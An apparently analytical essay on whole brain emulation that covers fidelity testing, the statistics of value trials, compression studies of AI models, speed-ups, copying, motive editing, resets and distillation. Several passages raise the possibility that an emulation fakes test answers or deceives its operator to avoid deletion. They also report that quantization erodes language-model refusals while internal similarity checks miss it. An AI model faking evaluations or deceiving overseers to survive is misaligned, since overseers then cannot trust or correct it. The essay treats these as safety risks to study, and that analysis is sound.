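Developers have to notice a change in an emulated person's values before they can repair it. In the most detailed proposal for measuring an emulation's fidelity, Linssen and Koene suggest comparing it with the original person on a large set of standardised tests. The evidence on whether this would work comes from simulations of small cortical circuits, simple statistics and experiments on compressed AI models.

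### What the proposed tests measure

Some of the tests measure network activity, such as how often neurons fire, how closely their spikes are correlated and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others measure behaviour, and psychologists already use many of them. In an N-back test, for example, a person watches a series of letters and reports when the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Other behavioural tests cover planning, attention, language, spatial reasoning and memories of one's own life.

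The aim is to match the original person's scores, because a developer who treated every higher score as an improvement would be building a different person. If the original had dyslexia, for example, Linssen and Koene would expect the emulation to have it too.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no standard set of tests exists for either network activity or behaviour, and that nobody knows which tests are essential or how closely an emulation's scores must match the original's. They regard even a comprehensive set as "necessary, but not sufficient". Because they expect uploading to change people's personalities and goals, they suggest testing an emulation immediately after the upload. That would help to distinguish copying errors from reactions to life as an emulation, but it would miss faults that take months to appear.

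Very few of the tests measure values. Linssen and Koene name several tests of memory and planning, but they cover social cognition and prosocial behaviour in one sentence that names no test. Of the questionnaires they name, those closest to measuring a person's outlook on life are about mystical experience and spiritual change. An emulation like Koenigs's patient with a very high IQ and severely impaired empathy could probably pass most of these tests.

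Developers could add moral dilemmas, games played for real money and difficult decisions from the person's own career. They would have to collect the original's answers before the scan, and should do so more than once because people are inconsistent. Suppose the retired judge answers 200 dilemmas, repeats them a month later and changes 16 of her answers. An emulation that differs from her first answers on 16 dilemmas matches them about as well as she did. Its values might still differ from hers if her changes went in both directions but all of its differences were towards harsher punishment.

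Answers to dilemmas also show only what someone says they would do. Linssen and Koene note that people sometimes fake their answers, and an emulated person might do so if they guess that their continued running depends on the results. Testers can design questions that expose inconsistencies. They could also restart the emulation from a saved state and present a temptation as part of its ordinary work, without mentioning a test.

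### Comparing a cheap emulation with a detailed one

No one can ask the original person new questions after the scan, so for situations that nobody thought of beforehand, developers would have to compare the cheaper emulation with the most detailed version they could afford. Linssen and Koene recommend this kind of comparison for checking the time step and the number of bits, because the same model is easy to run with different settings. Like the circuit studies, the comparison can't reveal errors that both versions share.

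The two versions won't match moment by moment, even if both are faithful. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, researchers removed all randomness from a simulated cortical circuit and then added one extra spike to one neuron. The circuit's activity rapidly diverged from its course without the spike. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the activity diverge.

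Neuroscientists already face this problem when they run one model on different simulators. According to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations*, they can often compare the results only statistically, for example by looking at the distribution of firing rates. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* (Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues, 2018) describes methods for making these comparisons.

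Some responses remain predictable despite chaos. *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2018) found that input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, could still make simulated cortical neurons fire at reliable times, though synaptic noise left substantial variation. Developers could therefore show the original and the simplified emulation the same picture many times and compare their typical responses.

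To compare values, testers would need to look at how often each emulation makes each choice. Suppose they offer a bribe to the judge's unpruned emulation many times, restarting it and slightly varying the circumstances each time, and it accepts in 2% of trials, while the heavily pruned version accepts in 4%. One trial of each would reveal almost nothing, since the unpruned version might happen to accept while the pruned one refuses. By a standard calculation, testers would need about 1,100 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the unpruned version costs $80,000 an hour and the pruned one $20,000, one-hour trials would cost about $110 million in total.

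### How many trials would be enough?

Developers would hope to see none of the most serious failures, such as helping someone to commit murder. But a faulty emulation might pass a short series of trials by luck. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

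So after 3,000 trials without a failure, developers could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. The table shows the cost of establishing various upper bounds with one-hour trials of the emulation that costs $80,000 an hour to run.

| Upper bound on failure rate | Trials without a failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $24 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $240 million |
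| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $2.4 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $240 billion |

If five minutes were enough for each trial, the cost of 3,000 trials would fall to $20 million. But even if the emulation passed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is high for an emulation with real power. If it made 100 comparable decisions a day, it could fail every ten days. A single failure in the trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630.

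The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble the situations the emulation will later face. An emulation could pass thousands of ordinary conversations if its fault showed only in hard dilemmas, as with Koenigs's patients. Testers should look for hard cases, but the bound would then apply to the mix of cases they chose, not to everyday work. They would also miss any situation nobody had imagined, and a simplified circuit can match the original until something disturbs it.

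One-hour trials also can't detect faults that take months to appear, as the compulsions of patients on dopamine agonists often did. Running the $80,000-an-hour emulation for a year would cost about $700 million, so 3,000 year-long trials would cost $2.1 trillion. Even at five times human speed, with a year of experience taking a fifth as many hours to run, the total would be about $420 billion. A more realistic programme of ten year-long runs at human speed would cost $7 billion. If none of the ten failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 26%.

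### What happens when developers compress AI models?

AI developers can run thousands of tests cheaply, and they have been compressing their models for years. Quantization stores a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in fewer bits. Pruning deletes some of the weights. Both resemble simplifications that an emulation's developers might make.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Sara Hooker and colleagues, 2019) found that compressing image-recognition networks barely changed their overall accuracy but made them worse at recognising less common kinds of image. The images on which the pruned and original networks disagreed were harder for people to classify. The damage was much more uneven with heavy pruning than with quantization.

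An average score can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 50 of those wrong but correctly answers 50 others it used to miss. Its accuracy is still 80%, although 100 answers have changed between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes "flips" and recommends measuring a compressed model's distance from its original as well as its ability. Some answers would flip even without compression, so *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reran an uncompressed model with different batch sizes to see how many changed. The judge's repeated dilemmas would serve the same purpose.

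Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested whether pruning made three language models more likely to rely on stereotypes. The questions didn't give enough information to answer them, so the correct answer was always "unknown". In one model, Mistral-7B, they removed half the weights using a method that considers both how strong and how active each connection is. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3.5%. But its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%, which is higher than random guessing would produce.

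The same treatment left the stereotype score of another model, Gemma-2-9b, unchanged at 6.5%. A cruder method deleted Gemma's weakest weights, which is the closest equivalent to deleting an emulation's weakest synapses. Even this barely changed Gemma's bias, although its perplexity rose sixfold. So general ability was a poor guide to bias in both directions. When Rath and Maliakkal used the activity-based method to prune 70% of the weights, bias rose sharply in all three models.

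Quantization can weaken safety training too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared the quality of models' answers with how often they refused harmful requests, across 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model that best kept its accuracy on one medical test after 4-bit quantization also had the largest loss of safety.

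Changes in values might be easiest to miss when they go in opposite directions. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) studied 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while average bias scores stayed about the same. Bias became worse towards some social groups and milder towards others. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. If emulations behaved similarly, simplification would mostly affect decisions the original person was already torn about. That is mildly reassuring about clear-cut matters, but people often want a trusted judge for the difficult ones.

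*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) separated real shifts from random flips in three small models. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of replies but had no clear effect on the overall rate of harmful ones. With 4 bits, one model became more willing to produce harmful content in one type of test, another became less willing in a different type, and the third showed no significant shift. Random errors as large as the rounding errors had little effect on average. The pattern of errors mattered, so developers couldn't judge the danger just from how much precision they had removed.

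Mild compression often does little harm. In Kadadekar's study, formats with roughly five to eight bits per weight changed refusal rates by less than three percentage points. Hua and colleagues found that behaviour changed four to six times as much in 4-bit models as in 8-bit ones. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization made every model in the study less toxic. These results are more encouraging for emulations with reduced precision than for pruned ones. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) cites earlier work in which quantization preserved trustworthiness more reliably than pruning at similar levels of compression.

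The comparison with brains is loose, however. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests late in training, and research cited by Kaya suggests that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of a reply and on a single pattern of internal activity. An adult's honesty has developed over decades and probably depends on many parts of the brain, which might make it sturdier. But if compassion relies on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, it could be as fragile as refusal. Brains also have noisy neurons and changing synapses, unlike trained language models. An emulation that kept its plasticity might repair some of the damage from pruning, or it might learn from the damage and become worse.

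Refusal rates and stereotype scores don't fully measure values, either. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how much pruning a human mind could tolerate. They are much better evidence that the usual measures of quality can miss large changes in behaviour, since researchers repeatedly found such changes.

### Reading the emulation's activity

Recording what happens inside the emulation may not let developers skip any of this testing because, as Linssen and Koene point out, scientists can't yet decode spiking activity in general. A developer might see that a million neurons fired differently after pruning without knowing whether the person had become less honest or was just thinking about something else.

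Linssen and Koene also worry that future decoding tools could expose an uploaded person's memories and thoughts. Such tools would threaten the person's privacy, but the same access would help testers. To detect a change in values, the tools would have to show what the person would do in situations that hadn't yet happened, not only what they were thinking about.

Internal measurements can miss a serious change even in language models, which are much easier to study than brain emulations. Kadadekar compared the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in quantized models and their originals. In every quantized model examined this way, the similarity score was above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, yet refusals had collapsed in some of them. A simple measure of how the wording of refusals had changed worked better, flagging all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous cases, although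 Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same models.

A close match to recorded brain activity could also be misleading. A speaker in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* worries that researchers could keep adjusting a flexible model until it fits the data, which would hide that the model is wrong. The dialogue suggests checking their methods on an artificial network that performs a known computation. Researchers would convert the network into a realistic model of brain tissue, generate fake scans of it, and see whether their methods recover the computation.

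Tests of values need a similar check. Developers could give a detailed emulation a known fault, such as the simulated equivalent of a high dose of a dopamine agonist, and see whether their tests detected it. If the tests missed the fault, passing them would be very weak evidence that a pruned emulation still had its original's values.

### Failed versions may be damaged people

Giving an emulation a fault on purpose might mean injuring a person. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement about the moral status of emulations or about which mental capacities would give them that status. If emulations can suffer, a version pruned so much that it fails its tests may be confused, frightened or in pain. Developers would probably have to create some versions like this to find out how much pruning is too much.

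The number of trials makes the problem worse. Three thousand one-hour trials add up to about four months of experience, and the testers would erase each hour before starting the next. Year-long trials would detect slow changes in values better, but a damaged version might suffer for most of a year before anyone noticed the fault. Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could itself damage it, and that the operator might be liable.

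The judge could consent to testing before her scan, but she couldn't know what a faulty version of her would experience. Linssen and Koene suggest that an emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. But a damaged version might ask for this because of the fault, or might plead to keep running when the original would have wanted it to stop. The operator would then have to decide whose wishes to follow.

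Developers could reduce the harm by testing simplifications on isolated circuits and animal emulations first, then starting with mild simplifications in emulated people and stopping at the first sign of distress. But circuits and mice can't answer moral dilemmas, so evidence about human values would still have to come from emulated people. Testers who stopped early would also never learn whether the distress was a passing reaction to uploading or the start of a lasting change.

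## What do speeding up, copying and editing do to an emulated person?

A developer can also get more work out of each dollar without simplifying any neurons. An emulation could run faster than a living brain, so that each hour of computing produces more thought. Its owner could copy it at the most productive moment of its day, or edit its motives so that it works harder. All of these changes would affect the emulated person's life, and some would change their character. Nobody has tried any of this, so the evidence comes from engineering estimates, long-term studies of living people, and arguments by economists and philosophers.

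### How fast could an emulation run?

The reference model advances in steps of 100 microseconds. A computer running it at human speed has 100 microseconds to finish each step, and at N times human speed it has 100/N microseconds. Binder assumes that all the processors must finish a step and synchronise before any can start the next.

Binder's central case uses 20,000 H100-equivalents, each of which handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each simulation step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for synapses and communication. At ten times, it must finish within 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone take. Binder therefore estimates a maximum of about five times human speed. At a hundred times, one round trip through the network would take up the whole step.

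Using 40,000 processors, as in the unpruned emulation, would cut the time needed to update the neurons to under six microseconds. If synapses and communication still took nine, the maximum speed would rise only to about seven times human speed. Aggressive synapse pruning would lower the maximum speed, because the emulation would fit on 10,000 processors and each would have twice as many neurons to update. On the same assumption, the heavily pruned emulation could run at only about three times human speed, although an hour of its thinking would still cost less.

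Binder's assumption about synchronising may be too strict. Signals take time to travel between neurons, so simulators such as NEST exchange spikes only as often as the shortest delay requires. This could greatly reduce the time spent on communication, but the 11 microseconds needed to simulate the neurons would still limit Binder's central case to about nine times human speed.

Going much faster would require simpler neurons or different hardware. Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons would cut the 11 microseconds to a small fraction of a microsecond. Longer time steps would also help, but they can cause false synchrony. Developers concerned only with cost would save little by simplifying neurons, because memory is the limit, but simplifying them becomes an obvious choice when a customer wants speed.

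*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future society of emulations, or "ems", and assumes the hardware route. Hanson expects ems to run on specialised, highly parallel machines, with cost rising roughly in proportion to speed, up to about a million times human speed. His typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step would last 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels 30 metres. At a million times human speed, light would travel three centimetres per step, so a machine that synchronised at every step would have to be tiny.

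Physics may allow some of this, but Binder's estimate better reflects what developers could do with current processors. That estimate greatly weakens one of the older arguments for emulation. Salamon imagined a project that used a four-year lead to give its emulated researchers four thousand subjective years, but at five times human speed they would get only twenty years.

### Living ten years in two

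Even at a fivefold speed-up, an emulated person would experience ten years in two calendar years. If the retired judge's emulation sent a colleague a question and got an answer eight hours later, she would have waited 40 hours. A monthly safety review would come once every five months of her life. She could slow down to talk to people at normal speed, but her owner would lose output whenever she did, so she might end up talking mostly to other emulations.

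More lived time means more opportunity for value drift, a change in what a mind aims at, whatever the cause. Long-term studies of people give a rough idea of how much change is normal. In 2000 the psychologists Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that measured the same people's personalities more than once. They looked at whether people kept their rank within a group, such as whether the most conscientious person was still the most conscientious years later. Over about seven years, the correlation was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at 30, and 0.74 between 50 and 70. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody changed rank.

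This is fairly good news for an emulation of a 60-year-old judge, especially as some of the apparent change is measurement error. But an emulation running at five times human speed would live through seven years in under 17 months, and correlations tend to fall as the time between measurements grows. In 2016, Mathew Harris and colleagues reported on 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them at 14 and who rated themselves at 77. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, partly because different people did the rating and because teenagers change more than adults. Still, an emulation at that speed could live through those 63 years in less than 13 calendar years.

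Values also seem fairly stable, but they can shift when someone's surroundings change. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed Ingrian Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants placed more importance on security and on the welfare of all people, and less on power and achievement.

Becoming an emulation would be a much bigger change. People's characters are probably stable partly because their surroundings are stable, with the same family, the same job, and friends who notice when they start behaving oddly. An emulated judge might lose most of that at once. The studies are therefore a reasonable baseline for a faithful emulation that lives much as its original did, but the character of an emulation that works alone at high speed could change much more.

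Faults in the update rules would also develop sooner. If a faulty rule strengthened synapses by an extra 0.1% each day, then after two calendar years they would be about twice as strong as they should be at human speed, and 38 times as strong at five times human speed. But a fault that takes 23 months to appear in a person would show up in under five months of testing at that speed.

Hanson is more optimistic about age itself. He notes that older people tend to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more agreeable and conscientious, and he expects most working ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more. But he also thinks minds become inflexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries ems could no longer compete with younger ones. At five times human speed, three subjective centuries would take 60 calendar years, so this is unlikely to affect the first emulations.

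Copying adds another source of drift. Two copies of the judge are identical at first, but one might spend ten subjective years on fraud cases and the other on custody disputes. If each copy independently had a 5% chance of drifting dangerously, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 copies did.

The values of a population could also drift without any individual changing. If half of 100 emulated workers refuse dishonest jobs and their owner copies whoever earns the most, the share who refuse could shrink with every round of copying. Maria Avramidou made this kind of evolutionary argument at the 2024 Foresight workshop. According to Rao, she asked which entities natural selection would act on, who would benefit in the long run and who would adapt as a result. She argued that value drift depends on the environment, which people can shape for the better. She wanted researchers to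 consider what incentives emulations might have to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with people, and how people could also benefit.

### Hanson's short-lived copies and small tweaks

Copies that exist for less than a day do most of the work in Hanson's imagined society. At the start of the working day, an em makes a copy of itself, which Hanson calls a "spur". The spur does a task, often lasting about a subjective hour, then ends or retires. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the original doesn't learn anything from the work.

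Hanson expects ems to remain recognisably human because brains are too complicated to redesign. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that an emulator can run a program nobody understands. That lack of understanding would also make the software hard to improve. *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an email exchange involving Hanson (2016), compares the task to working out a generic financial system from dozens of tangled old financial programs without their source code. The reply was that emulations won't be much like today's software, so such analogies are tricky.

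If Hanson is right, developers won't soon be able to write a new set of motives for an emulated person. But he expects about a thousand useful small tweaks to be available by the time emulations compete seriously for jobs. If one emulation had all thousand, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of damaging something important, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had caused such damage.

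Developers could also look for useful changes by trial and error. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes in a large number of copies. Most would become impaired or mentally ill, but a few might become more productive. The developer would keep those, delete the rest and start again. Because nobody would need to know why a change worked, this search might succeed even where the brain is too complex for someone to design improvements deliberately.

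Testing altered copies would be expensive at first. At $80,000 an hour for an unpruned emulation, running 1,000 of them for an hour each would cost $80 million, and an hour is too short to show whether a change does harm later. Hanson's argument therefore seems fairly strong for early emulations and weaker once computing is cheap. Selecting copies for their output also creates a safety problem, because a developer will keep any change that raises output, including one that makes a person less scrupulous.

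Some owners might not need to edit anyone. A critical review of Hanson's book on Econlib (2016) raises the question of why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most docile, "robot-like" workers. Choosing such a person would preserve trust by origin, because the emulation would have a real character that people had known for years. However, a reputation for docility offers little reassurance if the emulation's owner might have bad intentions.

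### Copies that serve a group

Shulman mainly argues that short-lived copies would favour a new kind of group, the superorganism, which he defines as a set of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The economic advantage comes from deleting copies freely. People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction, and they produce nothing while asleep. An owner could save an emulation's state regularly, find the state in which it worked best, copy that state whenever a short task came up and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could make emulations several times as productive on tasks that take less than about an hour. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion, while a member of a superorganism would accept it.

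Shulman doesn't think an emulation would need an inhuman mind to accept being deleted. Some people already believe that survival is a matter of psychological continuity, and they might regard the deletion of a copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. He notes that the survey didn't cover copies that exist side by side. Others might care more about a cause than about themselves, like a soldier willing to die for her country.

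Owners could then strengthen these attitudes through training. Even a fairly selfish emulation might want its own copies trained this way. If the judge knows she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she has a reason to want them to care about each other.

Saving and copying could make emulations more trustworthy in one respect. An owner could examine a saved state exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, and then run many copies that start with the motives found. Shulman suggests that rival countries could use joint teams of such copies to inspect each other's compliance with a treaty. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would prevent them from carrying military secrets home.

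The same method could staff an army or a police force with copies that never have doubts. Shulman writes that it could enforce a liberal constitution or create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He also describes a war in which a surprise attack would succeed but retaliation would destroy 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would regard those losses as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might accept them because it could replace its members from saved copies.

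The judge's reputation doesn't help much in predicting how a group of her copies would behave, because she earned it when she had only one life to lose and dealt with people unlike herself. The copies also share her blind spots. If a certain kind of flattery worked on her, it would probably work on all of them, so a panel of twelve copies would be a much weaker safeguard than a panel of twelve different judges.

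Hanson disagrees with Shulman about how far this would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepts that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. But he thinks shared values are hard to maintain because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances. If all copies come from one central mind, they can't keep what each has learned in a different job, and there may be no easy way to merge it. He adds that evolution has already made people good at working in loyal teams, so pushing them further might reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. Contracts could provide most of the benefits, since an emulation could agree before it is copied that each copy will end when it can no longer pay to run.

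Hanson's objections are convincing against a single superorganism that takes over the world, but less reassuring about small ones. A company with a few thousand copies of one devoted worker would fit Shulman's definition and could do a lot of damage if those copies served the wrong cause. Shulman made a similar argument about all intelligent software in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). The risk is not a reason to prefer trained AI, because developers can copy it just as easily.

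### Editing for diligence or obedience

An owner who could edit motives would probably begin by making the emulation more diligent, perhaps by strengthening the reward signals its brain produces when it finishes a task. The judge would then clear more cases, but she might also care more about finishing a case than about deciding it correctly. The dopamine evidence suggests that such a change could seem harmless for months and then turn into a compulsion.

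Editing an emulation to be obedient would weaken the safety case more. The judge has a reputation for honesty partly because she refused some requests from powerful people. If the owner of her emulation edits out the willingness to refuse, that record is no longer evidence of how the emulation will behave. The emulation would be only as safe as whoever gives the orders, and a thief could give orders without having to persuade the emulation.

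A narrower version of this edit is reasonable. AI developers want their systems to let people correct them and shut them down, and an emulation with great power should probably accept that too, but this requires much less obedience than carrying out any instruction. Someone could also edit an emulation to make it kinder or less vain. The result might be better than the original, but only testing could show whether it was.

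Binder doubts that an emulated person would be a good starting point even for careful editing. He thinks the effects of making someone much more intelligent would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an artificial system whose design developers control.

Emulation offers one useful safeguard, because the unedited person can be kept to check edited copies. A developer could make one small edit to one copy of an emulated judge and ask the original to review the copy's decisions. She would be a better critic of her edited self than any stranger, and reviewing one case in twenty would add only about 5% to the running cost. But she might miss a change she found flattering, and she couldn't review work that had become too advanced for her.

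### Could alignment wrong the emulated person?

Editing someone's motives would be a serious wrong if the emulation is a person. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue that the conflict between aligning an AI and treating it ethically is very hard to avoid. They imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma and makes her safe by methods much like those that AI developers use or propose. The company puts her in fake situations to see how she acts. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values.

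Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company may wrong her: creation for the wrong reasons, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and exclusion from political life. Some of these are hard to separate from good safety practice. For example, a tester who tempts an emulation without telling it about the test is deceiving it, but gets a more honest answer that way.

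Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's consent, or her saying she is happy, means little if the company produced it by altering her mind. A life that is good overall wouldn't justify the company's treatment of her either, because benefits don't generally cancel wrongs. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her later. A pleasant life for the finished Emma also doesn't benefit the earlier versions that the company deleted.

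Emma is an extreme case. She begins as an incoherent average of thousands of brains, so her makers have to shape nearly everything about her. A single stage of her training takes about ten million subjective years in under two calendar years, which at five times human speed would need a million copies running at once. By contrast, a faithful emulation of a decent volunteer would start with acceptable values and could consent before anyone changed anything. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating such beings until they have dealt with these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely.

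Their argument therefore gives developers an ethical reason, as well as a safety reason, to prefer a faithful copy, because it would need less correction. If simplification damages the emulated judge's values and developers try to repair them by editing, they could end up treating the judge much as the company treats Emma.

### Going back to a saved state

Resetting is the simplest way to limit drift. The operator saves an emulation in a known state, runs it for an hour or a day, deletes it and starts again from the same state. No copy has more than a day to change, however many years this continues. A fault that takes months of learning to develop would never appear, so resets could make even an emulation with inaccurate update rules fairly safe for short tasks.

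They would also erase everything it learned. The judge would wake each morning without knowing about yesterday's cases or this year's new laws. If someone had to brief her for an hour before each eight-hour day, she would lose an eighth of her working time. She would also depend entirely on whoever wrote the briefing. Emma's makers find that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday.

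Memory also protects against misuse. A human clerk who helps with a fraud in small pieces may realise after a few months what the pieces are for, but an emulation that forgets every evening can't. It also can't learn that the same person keeps trying to bribe it. If an emulated judge would accept a bribe in 2% of attempts, someone who could reset her after each refusal would have about an even chance of success within 35 attempts.

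People also disagree about whether a reset kills anyone. Hanson, quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, says that deleting a copy made a few hours ago "could usually be seen as a rather small loss". The article responds, "Really?" Bradley and Saad would count many of these deletions as the destruction of a distinct person. The copy's own opinion matters for safety as well as ethics. The judge might sincerely agree in the morning to be reset at six o'clock but feel differently at half past five, and an emulation that wants to survive has a reason to deceive its operator.

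Shulman proposes a compromise for longer jobs. The emulation would first learn what it needed, and the operator would then save its new state and make short-lived copies from that. If the judge spent ten days studying a new area of law and her copies then worked for a thousand days, the saved state would be only ten days older. This keeps most of the benefit of resets. But any drift during the ten days would pass to every later copy, so the operator would have to repeat the expensive tests on each new state before using it.

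## When does a simplified emulation become a different kind of AI?

Resetting, copying or editing an emulation leaves it running on simulated neurons, but distillation replaces them with a smaller neural network. Developers would run a detailed emulation, record what it does, and train the smaller network to do the same. Companies already make cheap AI models from expensive ones in a similar way, so the result might be closer to an ordinary AI trained on an emulation's behavior than to a copy of a person. Nobody has distilled a human emulation, so the evidence here comes from a thought experiment, AI models, networks trained on brain recordings, and argument.

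Simplification could save a very large amount of computation, but the amount is uncertain. The detailed reference model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 14,000 times Carlsmith's central 2020 estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain's work. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder gives the gap as three orders of magnitude, starting from an optimised program that needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's work takes more than 10²¹ operations per second, but that is about 70 times what the detailed model needs, so his range includes the possibility of no saving.

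A simplified emulation may also store too little information to reproduce a particular person. Binder estimates that describing one person's synapses takes about 2 petabytes. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, a thousand times less. Such a network could reproduce a particular person only if nearly all the detail in their wiring is redundant or irrelevant.

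### Replacing the judge's brain region by region

Suppose developers start with a faithful emulation of the retired judge and replace its regions with trained networks, one at a time. Each network receives the same inputs as the region it replaces and has to produce the same outputs. In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers described a similar replacement of a person's neurons with silicon chips, one by one, to argue that consciousness would survive. His chips do exactly what the neurons did, whereas a trained network only approximates its region and may do so badly for signals unlike those in its training data.

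The developers begin by replacing the early stages of hearing. This seems harmless, since about a million people have cochlear implants, which electronically replace the function of a damaged inner ear, and nobody thinks the implants change their values. The neurons in this region no longer have counterparts in the emulation, but testers can still compare the region's output signals with the originals. The judge keeps nearly all her memories, because few depend on this region.

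The next part to replace is the hippocampus, and there is a partial precedent for this. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a system that predicts the firing of one part of the hippocampus from the firing of another, then stimulates the tissue in the predicted pattern. It improved memory by about a third in a small group of epilepsy patients, but it assisted a hippocampus that was still there. If the judge's replacement couldn't store new experiences, she might resemble Henry Molaison, who lost much of both hippocampi in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He kept his personality and many older memories but could hardly form new ones. A replacement that did store experiences would also have to select them as her original hippocampus did, since what she remembers of a trial affects what she later believes about courts.

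Replacing the cortex is riskier because its synapses probably hold much of what the judge has learned about law and people. Training can transfer a memory only if the memory affects the signals the developers record. If nothing in the training brings up her first trial, the network won't learn about it.

Eventually, trained networks replace all the regions, and no simulated neurons remain. Each region still has its own network, as at the second of Sandberg and Bostrom's eleven levels of detail, so a tester could check whether the network that replaced her amygdala responds to a threat as her amygdala did.

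Keeping the regions separate takes more compute, though. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and the networks would have to reproduce the signals on all of them, even if most of those signals made no difference to what she did. To save more compute, a developer could merge the regions into a single network and train it to match only her words and actions.

| Stage | Do the parts correspond? | Do her memories remain? | Does it learn as she did? |
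|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation | Neuron by neuron | Yes, if the scan captured them | Yes, if the update rules are right |
| Early hearing replaced | Yes, except inside that region | Nearly all | Mostly |
| Hippocampus replaced | Yes, except inside that region | Many older ones | Only if the replacement selects and stores experiences as hers did |
| All regions replaced | Region by region | Those that affected the training data | Only if each network also copies how its region changes |
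| One network | No | Those that her recorded behaviour revealed | Probably not |

The intermediate stages would be messier than they appear in the table. A network trained on signals from real neighbours will receive slightly different signals once networks replace those neighbours. Training all the networks together until the emulation behaves correctly is the obvious remedy, but it can leave errors that cancel out. One network might send a signal at twice the proper strength while the next halves it. The judge's behaviour would look right, but neither network would still match the region it replaced.

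No single replacement clearly turns the judge's emulation into another kind of AI. The most useful line is probably where an artificial learning rule starts to determine how the emulation's beliefs change. Before that point, the judge's past conduct is some guide to how the emulation will respond to new experience, but afterwards it is evidence only of what the emulation was like at the start.

Lifelike behaviour can't show whether a system is a simplified emulation or a different kind of AI. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Eon contrasts its virtual fly with one from a 2025 paper by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The DeepMind team trained a controller by reinforcement learning, without a map of a fly brain's wiring. Both flies move realistically, but the DeepMind controller has no neurons to compare with a real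 fly's.

### Training on activity or on behaviour

The standard form of distillation comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. They trained a small "student" network on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave each possible answer, instead of only on the correct answers. If the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a small chance of being a 3, the student learns something about what 3s look like. In one experiment, the student never saw a 3 during distillation, yet it recognised 98.6% of 3s after the researchers adjusted one setting.

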